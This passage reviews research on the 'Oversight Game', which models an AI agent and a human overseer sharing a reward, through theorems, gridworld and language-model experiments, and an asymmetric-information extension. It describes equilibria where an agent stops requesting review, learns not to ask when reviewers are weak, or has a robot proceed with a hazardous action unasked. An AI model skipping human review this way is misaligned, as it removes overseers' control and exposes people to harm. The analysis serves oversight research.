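The discount factor γ makes this limit loose in long tasks. With m = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the person could lose up to 200. In Overman and Bayati's gridworlds, the penalty for an unsafe action is 50, so the limit would allow a loss as large as the penalties for four unsafe actions.

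### Safety with the least oversight

The second theorem uses a shared reward that contains only penalties:

shared reward = −(penalty, if an unsafe action goes ahead) − (cost of a request, if the agent asks) − (cost of overseeing, if the person oversees)

Some pairs of policies never let an unsafe action through. Overman and Bayati prove that the pair among these with the lowest expected oversight costs is an equilibrium, in the sense that neither player can increase the shared reward by any change that keeps the system safe. The penalty never applies to safe policies, so maximising the reward among them is the same as minimising oversight costs. The result requires that a safe pair exists, so reviews must be able to replace or stop the unsafe actions.

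The reward doesn't depend on whether the task gets done, so a shutdown can be the safe outcome with the smallest penalty, because it takes only one request and one review. If each review carries a total penalty of 0.15, stopping the system at the first of five risky steps gives a penalty of 0.15, while reviewing all five gives 0.75.

In the revised version, safety in this theorem is a hard constraint. A finite penalty can also produce it, if:

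penalty > (cost of a request + cost of overseeing) ÷ ((1 − γ) × h)

h is the smallest chance of an unsafe action under any policy that isn't completely safe. With costs of 0.1 and 0.05 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 50 is enough only if h is above 30%. If some policy has a 10% chance of an unsafe action, the penalty has to exceed 150. Even that may be too low, because the proof gives an unsafe action full weight whenever it happens, while the game discounts later rewards. The penalty for an unsafe action 100 steps ahead has only 37% of its full weight.

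To apply the game, the designer needs to know which actions are unsafe in each state. With a list of these actions available while the agent is working, the designer could block them or require approval for them without using the game. The game is more useful if the list exists only during training and the agent has to learn to recognise similar risks later.

### A safe equilibrium is not the only one

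Even with the right reward, the players may not find the safe equilibrium. The table uses the same costs to show the shared reward for one step where the proposed action is unsafe and a review would prevent it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.05 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.15 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the person to oversee. But it is also an equilibrium for the agent to play, acting without asking, and the person to trust it. Either would do worse by changing alone, because the agent would have the burden of making a request that nobody reads, or the person would have the burden of watching an agent that doesn't ask.

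*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves that even when players share a reward, a game can have equilibria far below the best outcome. Neither player switches because switching alone would lower the reward. Leonardos and colleagues likewise guarantee only that learning approaches an equilibrium, not necessarily the best one. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains how independent learners end up at a poor equilibrium. While the other player is still trying actions at random, the action needed for the best outcome can have a lower average reward than a safer-looking alternative.

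Whether that happens here depends on the costs. In the table, the agent does better by asking if the person oversees more than 0.2% of the time, so players who begin by experimenting will quickly leave the bad equilibrium. If a request costs 3 and the expected harm is 32, as at one step of the tool-use task described below, the person has to oversee more than 9% of the time for asking to be worthwhile. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. An agent with a reviewer that ineffective would learn to stop asking, and the reviewer would then have no reason to oversee.

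### What corrections do to the task

The third theorem limits how much the original task suffers. Suppose that each correction loses at most ε, measured by how much the original agent would go on to earn from that point, and that the system never shuts down. Then the total loss is at most:

ε ÷ (1 − γ)

Steps where the agent's own action goes ahead add no loss. In the worst case the person corrects every step, and the discounted losses add up to ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which gives the formula.

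With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10. The agent in the first gridworld earned only about 5.17 before anyone corrected it, so a limit of 10 would guarantee little there. But three corrections in a whole trip would lose at most 0.3. The larger difficulty is finding ε, because Overman and Bayati assume the person doesn't know the task's rewards, so the person can't check that a correction loses only a little.

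### Learning to avoid forbidden squares

Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a simulated 15-by-15 grid divided into four rooms. They trained an agent to cross it, fixed its policy, and then made a random quarter of the open squares forbidden. The agent's usual route now ran through several of them. The penalties were 50 for an unsafe move, 0.1 for a request, 0.05 for overseeing, and a small amount for every step. The simulated person knew which moves were safe but not which way the goal was, so when they reviewed a move, they replaced it with a random safe one.

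Both players learned by trial and error, each adjusting only its own policy. Violations fell to zero, and the agent still reached the goal, but it took longer and earned less reward than without oversight. In Lavaland, the grid used in the revised version, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero and the intervention rate settled at 28.2%.

In another Lavaland run, only the agent was penalised for requests (0.05 each) and only the person for overseeing (0.5). There were again no violations at the end. The agent asked at about 40% of steps and the person oversaw about 32%, so at roughly 8% of steps or more, the agent asked while the person was not overseeing. With m = 0.5, the weaker bound would permit a loss of 200 here if γ is 0.99, so the bound explains little of the good result.

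### Two language models and 144 scenarios

The second experiment uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 scenarios in which an AI agent uses software tools on a user's behalf. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a small decision problem with about ten steps, an average of two of them risky. Overman and Bayati used 114 scenarios for training and 30 for testing.

Both players in this experiment, including the "human", were copies of Qwen3-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, and each copy had its own small set of trainable weights. One had instructions to act as an AI assistant and the other as a human overseer. A request and a decision to oversee each carried a penalty of 3 points. Completing the task earned 30 points, halting it earned 3 to 9, and a safety violation lost 18 to 50.

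The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| | Both players, before training | Agent asks, after training | Overseer oversees, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | About 85% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The models were already cautious at risky steps, so training mostly taught them not to use oversight at safe ones. The gain at risky steps still matters because a review happens only when both players choose oversight. If each chose it independently 85% of the time, about 28% of risky steps would go without review. After training, at most about 1% do.

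The average reward on the test scenarios was 8.6, and individual runs averaged between 6.5 and 10.7. These figures include only the runs that the paper calls successful, so the average over all attempts could be lower.

For comparison, Overman and Bayati calculate the expected reward of simpler strategies in one scenario. A user asks the agent to let party guests in through a smart lock, but doesn't specify which emails count as invitations or when the guests' access should end. Never asking has an expected reward of −32, and reviewing every step has −18. They put the reward for reviewing only the two risky steps at about 21, but this appears to leave out the overseer's costs and the 30% chance that the first review halts the task. Counting both, as they do for constant review, gives about 11, which is still much higher than the other two.

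Several features made the problem easier than real supervision. Claude decided which steps were risky and wrote all the descriptions. The descriptions carry no risk labels, but in the one for setting the guests' access, Claude stated that the user gave no end time, and both models had instructions to choose oversight when a task was ambiguous. A working agent would have to notice the missing end time itself. The training also credited each choice only with the reward from the same step, so the models learned to recognise risky steps and did not need to plan ahead.

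Reviews also never failed to prevent the harm at a step where the agent asked and the overseer looked. The first risky step in the smart-lock scenario has an expected harm of 32, and a review lowers the two players' combined payoff by 6. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would prevent an expected loss of 4.4, so the best policy would be to skip the review.

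Finally, two copies of one model probably find the same steps suspicious, which makes it easier for them to choose oversight together. The experiment is good evidence that language models can learn this kind of coordination from a shared reward, but it doesn't measure how people would behave as the second player.

### What the game leaves out

Supervisors often override an agent without being asked, but the person in this game cannot. If the agent plays, overseeing has no effect, so the agent decides whether the person has any control at that step. A designer could require the agent to ask before taking some actions, as an autonomy profile does, but the person would still have to be overseeing.

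The game also doesn't model human fatigue. *The Oversight Game* is motivated by the problem that people who are asked too often stop giving useful responses, but in the game the hundredth review in a session has the same penalty and the same effect as the first. Only this fixed penalty discourages the agent from asking again.

Both players learn by the same method and at the same pace, which people can't do. Training in the first gridworld took 10,000 rounds of 32 episodes each. At one episode a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need about 667 working days. The players also learn from actual violations, so they need a safe place to practise. Overman and Bayati consider this feasible for experts, such as a doctor who uses an AI for paperwork. They see a harder problem for people who can't do the task themselves. A novice programmer may know only how to stop a file deletion, so each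 request prevents damage but also halts the work, which may teach the agent not to ask.

The game also assumes that both players see the same situation, although an agent often has information that its supervisor lacks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) removes this assumption. In its example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf, and its sensors detect that a bracket is giving way. The operator can't see this. To her, a safe retrieval is worth 430, a hazardous one is worth −840, and 30% of such proposals are hazardous, so the average value is 49. If she treats a request as routine, she will let the retrieval go ahead. The robot predicts this, and a request carries a penalty of 100, so it goes ahead with the hazardous retrieval without asking.

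The outcome changes if the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. She can then infer from a request that the shelf is unsafe, and she stops the retrieval. The robot doesn't know how much the operator cares about such accidents and puts the chance that she would stop it at only 50%. Even so, Tong calculates that this arrangement gains an average of 96 per proposal over never asking. Without this arrangement, the operator may have to learn about hazards from accidents. In the example, a hazardous retrieval topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time.

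A request conveys this information only if the robot is selective. With Tong's values, the operator should stop a retrieval when the chance of a hazard is above 34%. Suppose one retrieval in 100 is hazardous and the robot always asks about the hazardous ones. If it also asks about more than 2% of the safe ones, a request no longer raises the chance of a hazard to 34%, and an operator who knows this will let every retrieval go ahead.
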